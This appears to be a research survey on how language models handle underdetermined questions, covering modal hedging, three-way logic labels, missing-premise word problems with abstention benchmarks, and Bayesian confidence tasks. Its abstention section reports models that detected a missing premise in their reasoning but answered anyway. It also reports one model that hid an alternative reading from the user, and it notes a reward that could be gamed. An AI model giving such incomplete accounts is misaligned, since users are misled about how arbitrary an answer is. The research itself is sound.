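Hasan and colleagues asked each question in a plain form, such as "Is it true that...?", and in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer. They measured accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and called the lower figure the model's "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses has a floor of 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model got 54.8% of all questions right but had a floor of 0.095, because it nearly always answered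 "yes".

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest at 0.675, and Opus 4.7 had 0.570.

These floors overstate how much trouble the strongest models have with words like "probably". On the plain questions, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences, and Opus 4.7 was right 89% and 87% of the time. Both did far worse when the question was negated. Ambiguous wording may explain part of the drop, since "yes" in reply to "Does it not follow that he might be there?" can mean that it does follow. Accuracy across all models was 29% with that wording, compared with 49% to 58% for the other negated forms. The weaker models struggle even with the plain questions, and only 10 of the 29 models would score above 0.5 on those alone.

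Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which probably lowered the scores. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asking Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in 2024, to reason step by step raised its score on uncontroversial inferences from 74% to about 90%.

Small changes of content mattered too. Sonnet 4.6 correctly rejected the step from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both" in 96.5% of plain questions about two people at one party. It rejected the step in only 56.5% of questions where one person would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. The logical form is the same, so the answer key counts the difference as error. But a reader could assume that the presentation is at the event. The person then can't present without attending, so "probably both" does follow. The model may have used ordinary knowledge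 that the researchers meant to exclude.

### True, false and unknown

Instead of choosing a modal word, a model can label a statement as true, false or unknown. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) defines the labels for a set of premises S and a statement H, where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not":

- true if S ⊨ H
- false if S ⊨ ¬H
- unknown if S entails neither.

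If the story rules out only the red box, "the toy is in the blue box" is unknown, and so is "the toy is not in the blue box". Negating a statement swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. A researcher can therefore ask a model about a statement and its negation separately and check that the two answers are consistent. A model that always answers "unknown" passes this check, so the researcher still needs the answer key.

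A model may also answer "unknown" because it is unsure or cautious, even when the premises settle the answer. The same paper counts this as an error and separates it from cases where the premises leave the answer open. Offering "unknown" as an option can also influence the answer, as the title of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) suggests.

The definitions above use the open-world reading, which treats a fact as unknown if the premises neither state nor imply it. The closed-world reading, common in databases, treats such a fact as false. Each is sensible in some settings. If an airline's full timetable shows no Sunday flight, there isn't one, but a friend's list of flights she has taken doesn't support that conclusion. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) examines this difference with pairs of scenarios that share the same question and facts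 but differ in how much the source covers.

Hidden-object stories use both readings. The list of boxes is closed, so the toy can't be in a box the story doesn't mention. The list of exclusions is open, so if the story excludes only the red box, the toy could still be in the green one. People make these assumptions without noticing, but a researcher who writes less familiar scenarios should spell them out.

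*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can follow whichever rule the prompt gives them. In one example, a software service may deploy to production (go live) when it has passed its unit tests (checks on its individual parts) and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The question is whether Service F may deploy.

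1. Apply the rule to the known facts. It requires approval, which the record doesn't show, so "Service F may deploy" doesn't follow and the label isn't "true".
2. Look for an explicit statement that Service F may not deploy. There is none, so the label isn't "false" on that ground.
3. Apply the rule for missing facts. The label is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule.

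Researchers can also use a local closed-world rule, which treats a missing fact as false only if the prompt lists that kind of fact as complete. If the prompt lists permission to deploy as complete, the label is "false"; otherwise it is "unknown". The evidence about Service F is the same under each rule, so a researcher who doesn't specify the rule can't fairly mark either answer wrong.

*ClosureBench* contains 320 scenarios, each presented under all three rules. In 192 of them, the correct label depends on the rule. Overall accuracy hides failures to follow the rule, for the same reason as in the hidden-object stories. A fixed baseline got 70% of all questions right without getting any of the 192 scenarios right under all three rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 93.6% of all questions right, but only 77.4% of those scenarios right under all three rules. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 71.2%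 and 18.2%.

Mistral Medium 3.5 got 95.6% of all questions right. In nearly all its errors, it answered "unknown" under the local rule even though the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete. When the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, it asked for more information in 23% of the cases where it should have denied the request. The prompt already contained everything the model needed, so these answers were mistakes even though they look cautious.

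Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, got 99.3% of the 192 scenarios right under all three rules, so unclear instructions probably don't explain the other models' errors. Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### When "may" is true but too weak

The answer "it may be in the blue box" is still true when the toy must be there, so a researcher who marks it wrong has to assume the conversational norm that speakers should make the strongest claim their evidence supports.

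Listeners rely on this norm when they interpret a hedge. Suppose someone who has looked in some of the boxes tells you that the toy may be in the blue one. "Must" would have been just as short and more informative, so you infer that the speaker didn't know enough to say it, and that the toy might be somewhere else. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It isn't part of the literal meaning of "may", because the speaker can add "in fact, it must be" without contradicting themselves.

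Li and colleagues asked which wording was "more adequate to describe the situation". That question favors the more informative of two true sentences, so their answer key is reasonable. If they had asked whether it is true that the toy may be in the blue box, the right answer would have been "yes" in both versions.

The models' main weakness in these stories was choosing "has to" too readily, which is wrong with or without the norm. But researchers need the norm to detect excessive hedging, because without it a model that always answered "may" would get a perfect score.

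The norm might explain some of the errors that Hasan and colleagues counted. In one template, the question is whether "Savir must be at the party" implies "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". The correct answer is "yes", because whatever is certain is also probable. Someone who takes "probable" to mean "probable but not certain" could well answer "no". The models were right on 63% of the questions from this template, but yes-or-no answers don't show which mistakes came from that interpretation.

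### Formal validity and everyday acceptability

The implicature from "may" is one of several inferences that people commonly draw although standard logic doesn't license them. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, built a test around such inferences, with 20 problems for each of ten patterns. They labelled each of the 200 problems for formal validity and for whether people would accept the inference in everyday reasoning. Models were asked whether the conclusion followed and answered "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The test covered four reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before they answer, and three ordinary models.

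When the two labels agreed, the reasoning models were right every time. They never accepted the inference "It must be raining or snowing. Therefore, it must be raining", an error similar to choosing "must" while two boxes remain. When the labels disagreed, the models usually followed formal logic.

One of the disputed patterns is the implicature itself, the step from "It might be raining" to "It might not be raining." Formally this doesn't follow, since "might" is still true when rain is certain. The reasoning models gave the everyday answer, "yes," in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the ordinary models when they wrote out their reasoning and 61.7% when they didn't. The averages for the ordinary models cover only three models, which differed widely.

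This doesn't show that reasoning models hedge badly. The prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and "no" is a good answer to the literal question. A model could reject the inference on logical grounds and still use "must" rather than "may" whenever its evidence allowed. To find out whether models hedge badly, researchers would have to test how they word their own answers, as well as which inferences they accept.

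Another pattern can make hidden-object stories ambiguous. From "the toy may be in the green box or the blue box", most people would conclude that it may be in the blue box. In standard logic this doesn't follow, because the first sentence is true even if only the green box is possible. On such problems, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer 58.8% of the time, and the ordinary models at least 96.7% of the time. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by stating which boxes the toy is not in, as Li and colleagues did.

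Even the formal label can depend on a disputed theory. Classical logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" entails "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Reasoning models rejected such inferences, as people ordinarily do, in only 1.3% of cases. But *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject this account of the English word "if", and by most theories of "if", accepting the inference is a mistake.

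The everyday labels come from patterns well known in logic, philosophy and linguistics, but Ozeki and colleagues haven't checked the individual problems with large numbers of people.

Telling models which standard to use helped, but not equally for both standards. When told to use strict formal logic, the reasoning models nearly always matched the formal label on the disputed problems. When told to judge what people would naturally infer, they all moved towards the everyday label, some much further than others. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b still matched the formal label 48% of the time and the everyday label 49%.

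## Scenarios with a necessary premise removed

A researcher can also make an underdetermined scenario by deleting a premise that a problem's single answer depends on. The original and the shortened version form a matched pair. Most studies of this kind start from arithmetic problems, which are available with answers in large public collections.

### When a premise counts as missing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, start from a set of premises P, a question Q and the set of answers that the premises entail:

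F(P, Q) = {A : P ⊨ A, and A answers Q}

Removing one premise from P leaves P′. The shortened version is a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars count the answers in a set. The full premises must entail exactly one answer, and the remaining premises must not. Deleting a premise can't make anything new follow, so "not one" has to mean none. Many answers are still compatible with what is left, but the premises entail none of them.

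Suppose Sam buys 4 notebooks at $3 each and pays with a $20 note. How much change does he get? The notebooks cost $12, so he gets $8. Without "at $3 each", his change could be anything from nothing to almost $20.

The same deletion fails if the story also mentions that Sam spent $12, because a reader can divide by 4 and recover the price. It can also fail because readers supply the missing fact themselves. If a shop sells 5 notebooks a day and is open 7 days a week, it sells 35 a week. Delete the opening days and many people will still answer 35, while others will wonder whether the shop closes on Sundays. (Information can also be partly sufficient, which calls for a different kind of scenario.)

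Fan and colleagues took problems with two or three numerical conditions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and deleted one condition at random from each. A program can't reliably detect which problems are still solvable after a deletion, so people checked them and removed those that were. This left 582 pairs of original and altered problems. They also made 58 pairs from competition mathematics, choosing each deletion by hand.

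Their other two sets don't pair each question with an intact version. One has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). The other has 300 stories, each followed by a question from a different story. After a story about someone's cookies, for example, the question is how many pencils she has.

### How often models answer anyway

Fan and colleagues gave these problems to five ordinary models and seven reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. They used no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). GPT-4o judged whether each reply abstained. The table gives results for some of the models on the GSM8K pairs.

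| Model | Reasoning model? | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, premise removed | Abstained, premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote far more when a premise was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was an exception and had the highest abstention rate in the table.

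The models rarely abstained on intact problems (0.5% of the time for GPT-4o and 0.2% for DeepSeek-R1). In signal detection terms, with a missing premise as the signal and abstaining as the response, GPT-4o has a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of 1.3, while DeepSeek-R1 has 1.9 for both. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to separate the two kinds of problem less well and to have a higher threshold for abstaining. These estimates are rough because DeepSeek-R1's 0.2% is one problem out of 582.

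Models abstained far more often when the gap was obvious. When the question had nothing to do with the story, DeepSeek-R1 abstained 84.3% of the time and GPT-4o 96.3%. On competition problems, where finding the gap takes some mathematics, the rates fell to 3.8% and 15.4%.

A little training was also enough to make another model reason at length about such problems. Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote longer replies to the GSM8K problems and abstained less.

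Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six overlapping kinds:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model was trained
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a needed detail
- the asker's intention is unclear.

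Only the fifth kind corresponds to a missing premise, and even there the test can remove more than one premise. For three of the mathematics and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted all the text before the final question. Sam's problem would become "How much change does he get?", which is much easier to recognise as incomplete than a story missing one price.

Two reasoning models were compared with the ordinary models they were built from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71% of the questions that called for it, and s1.1, its reasoning version, on 43%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66%, and its reasoning version on 46%. The average drop was 24 percentage points, although both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy further but left abstention flat or made it worse.

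Some of that drop may come from the set-up. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer" before s1.1's reply, and an answer format can change how often a model abstains. They used a small Llama model as the judge, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time. They also told the judge whether each question called for abstention, which could have influenced its verdicts.

QuestBench (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) has more closely matched pairs. Each of its grade-school mathematics questions is missing one variable and has an answerable partner. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 500 test questions from QuestBench and 500 from AbstentionBench. They also tested people on a small selection of the questions.

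Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the people did. The 83 people included in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they did better on answerable ones, and they took about as long on both kinds. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had seen examples of each kind and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem in a free reply, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

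This September 2026 study replicates the main finding about reasoning training in newer open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary ones. The evidence that models reason for longer when information is missing was weaker, with a probability of 85%.

The figures above for OpenAI and Google models come from systems that have since been replaced, so these results don't give current abstention rates for the leading commercial models. *AgentAbstain* tested newer commercial models, but on tasks that involve acting with software tools, which are too different from word problems for a direct comparison.

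### Noticing the gap without reporting it

A model that answers an unanswerable problem may have failed to detect the missing premise, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The final reply often doesn't show which, so researchers look at what happened before the reply.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read reasoning traces one paragraph at a time and report whether each paragraph expressed doubt that the problem gave enough information. On the GSM8K problems with a missing premise, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces expressed this doubt, first doing so around the second paragraph on average. Yet DeepSeek-R1 abstained only 16.5% of the time.

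Hedging words in the reasoning trace followed the evidence much more closely than the final answers did. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 4 times per reply when the problem was intact and 45 times when a premise was missing. Replies to the problems with a missing premise were 2.6 times as long, so length explains only part of the increase.

GPT-4o's judgements about doubt were unstable, so Fan and colleagues ran each check three times. They report the rates only for problems with a missing premise. Without a rate for intact problems, it's hard to tell how much of the 95.5% is recognition of the missing premise and how much is the passing doubt these models express about almost anything.

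Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a stricter test, in which a judge checked the whole trace for explicit recognition that information was missing or ambiguous. They tested two open reasoning models on problems from Fan and colleagues and on four AbstentionBench subsets, including medical questions.

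| Outcome on unanswerable questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Recognised it and answered anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

The middle row is the difference between the detection and abstention rates. It assumes that a model never abstains without detecting the gap, which held for all 200 abstentions that Gu and colleagues checked by hand. By this measure, both models often detected a gap and answered anyway, but more of their failures came from not detecting it. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found near-universal suspicion, but the two studies used different models, questions and standards for detection.

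Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used mathematics problems made unanswerable in several ways, such as by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. They interrupted the model's reasoning at points where it wrote "wait" or started a new paragraph, and asked it to answer immediately. They separately asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable.

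Many models that went on to fail could abstain when interrupted, and many could correctly explain why the question was unanswerable. But asking for that explanation reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a model might find the missing premise only because it was prompted to look for one.

Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions more than 80% of the time. This is better evidence than the explanations, since the classifiers had to classify both kinds of question without a hint.

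Their results also show that a model that fails to abstain doesn't always give an answer. On unanswerable problems in the test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 16.9% of the time and gave an unsupported answer 27.8% of the time. In the remaining 55.3%, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. A study that reports only the abstention rate doesn't distinguish these unfinished responses from unsupported answers.

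### What the remedies changed

A prompt can sometimes make models abstain much more often on unanswerable questions. When Gu and colleagues told models to check first whether all the necessary information was available, abstention on these questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% in the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% in Qwen3. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points in each. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention with a system prompt describing when not to answer, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. Since a prompt adds no knowledge of the problem, much of the original failure probably came from a high threshold for abstaining or from not checking for missing information.

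Gu and colleagues' main remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model checks the information it has and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. Training rewards the model for following its verdict and for reaching the right outcome, and penalises abstaining on an answerable question more heavily than answering it wrongly.

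After this training, the models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. This figure is high partly because the method requires the model to state its verdict and rewards it for following that verdict. Detection rose to 88.7% in the DeepSeek model. In Qwen3 it reached 72.9%, almost exactly the rate with the prompt alone.

Liu and colleagues ran their classifier during the reasoning, without retraining the model. When it indicated that the question was probably unanswerable, they inserted an instruction not to guess and encouraged the model to finish early. The instruction was essential, because early stopping alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsupported answers from 16.6% to 30.3%. Some traces that would have run out of tokens ended in guesses instead.

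Tsvilodub and colleagues used a reward that discourages a model from continuing to reason after it has noticed the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first in which a judge finds a mention of missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains, its reward is 1 − 0.375, or 0.625, when the trace has 20 sentences and about 0.92 when it has 6.

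A model could also raise its reward by delaying any mention of the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the traces mostly became shorter instead.

| Remedy | Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve (Gu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% → 88.5% | 91.8% → 86.8% |
| Judge-Then-Solve (Gu and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 21.1% → 72.4% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
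| Classifier and instruction (Liu and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| Classifier and instruction (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Efficiency reward (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Average of four models | up 17.5 points | down 3 points |

The rows come from different questions, so they don't rank the methods. (For the efficiency reward, the table uses the gain from the results section of the study; its abstract gives 14.7%.)

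The efficiency reward does not explain all of the improvement in abstention. Training the same models on accuracy alone also made them abstain more, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. The reward's clearer benefit was shorter reasoning. On unanswerable questions, it reduced the average trace from 1,261 tokens to 591, compared with 1,170 after training on accuracy alone. A simple length penalty reduced the average further, to 243 tokens, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points.

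### Overconfidence or a reasonable guess

A model that answers a question with a missing premise is not necessarily overconfident. People often answer incomplete questions, and often they should. For example, somebody who asks "Who is the prime minister?" usually means the one in their own country. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people who answered the unanswerable questions in their study had often made a specific assumption or settled on one reading of an ambiguous question.

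*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) suggests that a model that fails to abstain has answered a different question from the one it was asked. The method reconstructs the question from the reasoning trace alone and compares it with the original. If a model had assumed that Sam's notebooks cost $3, the reconstructed question would probably include that price. The system abstains if the two questions don't match.

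The method's score measures how often it abstained when the model's answer would have been wrong and let the answer stand when it would have been right. Across nine datasets, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.2% with this method and 64.8% with the best alternative. Only three of the datasets contained unanswerable questions, which means much of the score reflects how the method handled ordinary mistakes. Even a clear mismatch between the original question and the substitute doesn't show whether the substitute was a sensible reading of the original or an invention.

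In some of the experiments, the models' answers are unlikely to be reasonable guesses. Liu and colleagues told their models not to introduce any assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so a model that supplied a price was not helping in the way the user had asked. The experiments by Fan and colleagues are harder to interpret because they gave no instructions about assumptions, and a person who sends a word problem normally expects a number back.

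The kind of assumption matters too. In a limited look at the traces, Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that models tended to estimate missing numbers, for example by assuming a typical number of students for a campus and calculating from it. No convention sets such a number, so the asker may have meant a different one. A model may also have memorised the original problem from a public dataset and filled in the deleted number.

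Fan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which s1.1 had to add two undefined Greek letters. In its reasoning, the model narrowed the answer to "either 17 or 63", depending on whether the letters stood for their places in the alphabet or their values as Greek numerals. In its reply, it answered 63 and explained the Greek numerals but left out the other reading, so a user would not have known how arbitrary the choice was.

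Researchers could test the two explanations by also asking people to fill in the missing fact. If nearly everyone supplies the same value and the model does too, the premise was effectively implied. If people's values vary widely and the model still answers without hedging, it has guessed without telling the user. Even then, the model may not be overconfident. If its trace contains repeated doubts about the question, it may have low confidence and answer because its training rewarded answers.

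### How to score a declared assumption

A reply can also state the assumption: "The price isn't given, but if the notebooks cost $3 each, Sam gets $8 back." Such a reply falls between committing outright to $8 and abstaining, and existing judges treat it inconsistently.

The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used counts a reply with sufficient caveats as an abstention, so it would probably give this reply credit. Fan and colleagues showed their judge only the last two paragraphs of each reply, so if the model stated its assumption at the start and ended with "$8", the judge would see an ordinary answer. For the undefined formulas and mismatched stories, they also told the judge to count any formula with variables as an answer. If Sam's problem were in one of those sets, "$20 minus four times the price" would therefore count against the model, even though the remaining premises support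 exactly that answer.

A model that assumes the missing premise should earn the same credit as one that abstains if its final reply makes clear that the problem doesn't supply the premise and that the answer depends on it. If the instructions forbid assumptions, the reply fails the task but still counts as noticing the gap.

| Reply to the version without the price | Mark |
|---|---|
| "He gets $8." | Wrong |
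| "The notebooks cost $3 each, so he gets $8." | Wrong, because it presents an invented price as a fact |
| "The price isn't given. If it's $3, he gets $8." | Correct, as a declared assumption |
| "He gets $20 minus four times the price." | Correct, as a conditional answer |
| "The price isn't given, so I can't tell." | Correct, as an abstention |

The final answer gets no credit for an assumption that appears only in the reasoning trace, because the user may never see the trace. On the intact version, the model has to answer $8 and treat the price as a stated fact, so it can't get credit by adding "if the price is $3" to every answer.

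Researchers should still count declared assumptions separately from abstentions, because the two can have different consequences. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The answer "For a 20 kg dog, 100 mg" is correct, but an owner in a hurry might remember only the 100 mg, so asking for the weight would be safer.

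## Scenarios in which probability theory gives the right confidence

When a scenario includes the odds, a researcher can use probability theory to calculate exactly how confident a model should be, then mark the model's confidence as too high or too low. The toy story doesn't include the odds, so it can't be used to test numerical confidence.

The scenario has to supply a prior, which is the probability of each possibility before any evidence comes in, and likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each possibility. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of a possibility H given the evidence:

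posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood under H) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all possibilities)

### Two bags of chips

Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draws four chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Three are red and one is blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

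1. The prior is 0.5 for each bag.
2. The mostly red bag produces these four draws with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1029.
3. The mostly blue bag produces them with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0189.
4. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for the mostly red bag is 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 0.84.

Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Only the number of red chips minus the number of blue matters, so 12 red and 10 blue give the same odds as 3 red and 1 blue.

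| Chips drawn | Share of red | Surplus of red | Warranted confidence in the mostly red bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | 75% | 2 | 0.84 |
| 12 red, 10 blue | 55% | 2 | 0.84 |
| 12 red, 4 blue | 75% | 8 | 0.999 |

A model that judges by the proportion of red chips will be too unsure after a draw of 12 red chips and 10 others, compared with 3 and 1, and will treat 12 and 4 as no stronger evidence than 3 and 1. A researcher who used only one of these draws could easily miss the mistake.

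The story has to state how the bag is chosen, how many chips each bag holds and whether drawn chips are put back, because small changes to these details can change the answer a lot. If a die decides the bag and only a six picks the mostly red one, the posterior for that bag after drawing 3 red chips and 1 blue is 0.52. If instead each bag holds ten chips and drawn chips are not put back, the posterior is 0.94.

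Psychologists have given people problems like this since the 1960s. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gives ChatGPT the instructions from one such experiment. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark, urn B holds one light and two dark, and a die roll of 1 to 3 selects urn A. If one ball is drawn and it is dark, the probability that it came from urn A is 1/3. If a roll of 1 to 4 selected urn A, the probability would be 1/2, so the right answer depends on how likely each urn was to be selected as well as on the ball drawn.

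### One coin, two confidences

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The coin lands heads 6 times in 8 flips.

The probability that the next flip is heads is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is 7/10, or 0.70. The probability that the coin favours heads, meaning that its chance of heads is above one half, is about 0.91. (Under a uniform prior, this equals the chance that a fair coin gives at most 6 heads in 9 flips, which is 466/512.)

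Both numbers are correct, because a coin that lands heads 55% of the time favours heads, but its next flip is nearly as likely to be tails. The two probabilities move further apart with more flips. After 60 heads in 80 flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.74, while the probability that the coin favours heads is above 0.9999.

The question "How confident are you in heads?" is ambiguous because it could be about the coin or the next flip. An answer of "91%" is right about the coin but far too high for the next flip, and a researcher can't tell which one the answer refers to.

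### Small and large models err in different directions

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the bag task to test how models change their answers as evidence arrives. It tested seven older open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in four environments. Two of these, a coin and a film recommender, have exact reference answers. In the other two, models judge social conflicts and the urgency of medical symptoms from written accounts, which have no exact likelihoods.

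In the coin environment, Samanta and colleagues showed a model up to 100 flips of a coin whose true chance of heads was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. After each partial history, they asked it to "Predict the next flip", with A and B standing for heads and tails. They took the token probability of the letter for heads as the model's confidence in heads.

Models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, so each question was asked twice with the letters swapped, and the two results were averaged. If a model gives heads 0.80 when heads is A and 0.60 when heads is B, the average is 0.70. Averaging removes the preference completely if the preference adds the same amount to the letter's probability each time. However, a model that always answers A averages 0.50, which looks like perfect balance even though the model has ignored the flips.

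All the models generally moved in the right direction, and the larger ones separated the three coins more clearly. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

The format also affected error, mostly for small models. In the multi-turn version each flip came in its own message, and in the single-turn version one message listed the whole history. Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest gap between the two versions. Its average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten flips per message, and 18.2 with all 100 flips in one message. The final message always gave the running totals, so the model didn't have to count the flips.

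The coin results need some care because the prompt described the coin only as having "an unknown bias", while the reference answer is based on a uniform prior. Someone who expects most coins to be roughly fair could reasonably say 0.57 after 6 heads in 8 flips, instead of 0.70. This difference in priors could excuse some early caution, but it matters much less by the hundredth flip. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the same person would say 0.71, compared with 0.75 under the uniform prior.

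The more serious problem is that a model's token probabilities need not match the odds when it is asked for a prediction. If heads has a 70% chance, the best prediction is heads every time. A model that reasoned perfectly could therefore put 99% of its token probability on heads, and this method would record it as severely overconfident. The token probability would be 0.70 only if the model matched its predictions to the odds, which the prompt doesn't ask it to do. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) avoids this problem in some of its prompts by asking a model to flip a fair coin or pick a Shakespeare play uniformly at random, so the token probabilities should match the odds.

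The same problem may explain an odd result from the recommender scenario. Models read average ratings for four types of user, then saw one user's ratings of 50 items with the film titles removed. They had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating for another item. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

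| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models came closer to the reference on the user's type but moved away from it on the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use what they infer about the user. They may be right, but a model that names only the most likely rating would produce the same pattern. If the reference gives four stars a 40% chance and the model puts all its probability on four stars, the distance is 60, even though four stars is the best single answer. Doing the same for the user's type adds little distance once the ratings point clearly to one type.

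Some distance is also unavoidable here, because the reference uses the full spread of each type's ratings and the models saw only averages.

### Reasoning and code close most of the gap

The models in BayesBench had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), a University of Oxford study, let newer models reason before answering and asked them for probabilities.

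The main environment, ProteinWorld, consists of invented proteins with invented properties, so a model can't have read about them. The prompt gives the prior, how each property is distributed in each protein, and the results of the experiments so far. The model has to give the probability that each protein is the hidden one. There were five worlds with eight proteins each, and every protein was the hidden one once, for a total of 40 runs of six experiments each.

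In a small example with four equally likely proteins, an experiment measures one property at −1.47. This property averages −0.78 in Xylocorein and 0.94 in Nebulase. By Bayes' rule, the probability is 0.967 for Xylocorein, 0.033 for Nebulase, and close to zero for the other two. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning. With reasoning, it got both numbers exactly right.

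This was typical of the newer models. Without reasoning, they often named the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The two older models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Microsoft's Phi-4, did little better than guessing. By the end of a run, an ideal reasoner that also chose its own experiments assigned the true protein a probability that was, on average, over 30 percentage points higher than any of the five models did.

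Three of the five models, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4, also had a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, they came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they were shown, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens.

Filbry and colleagues score the distance from the exact posterior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

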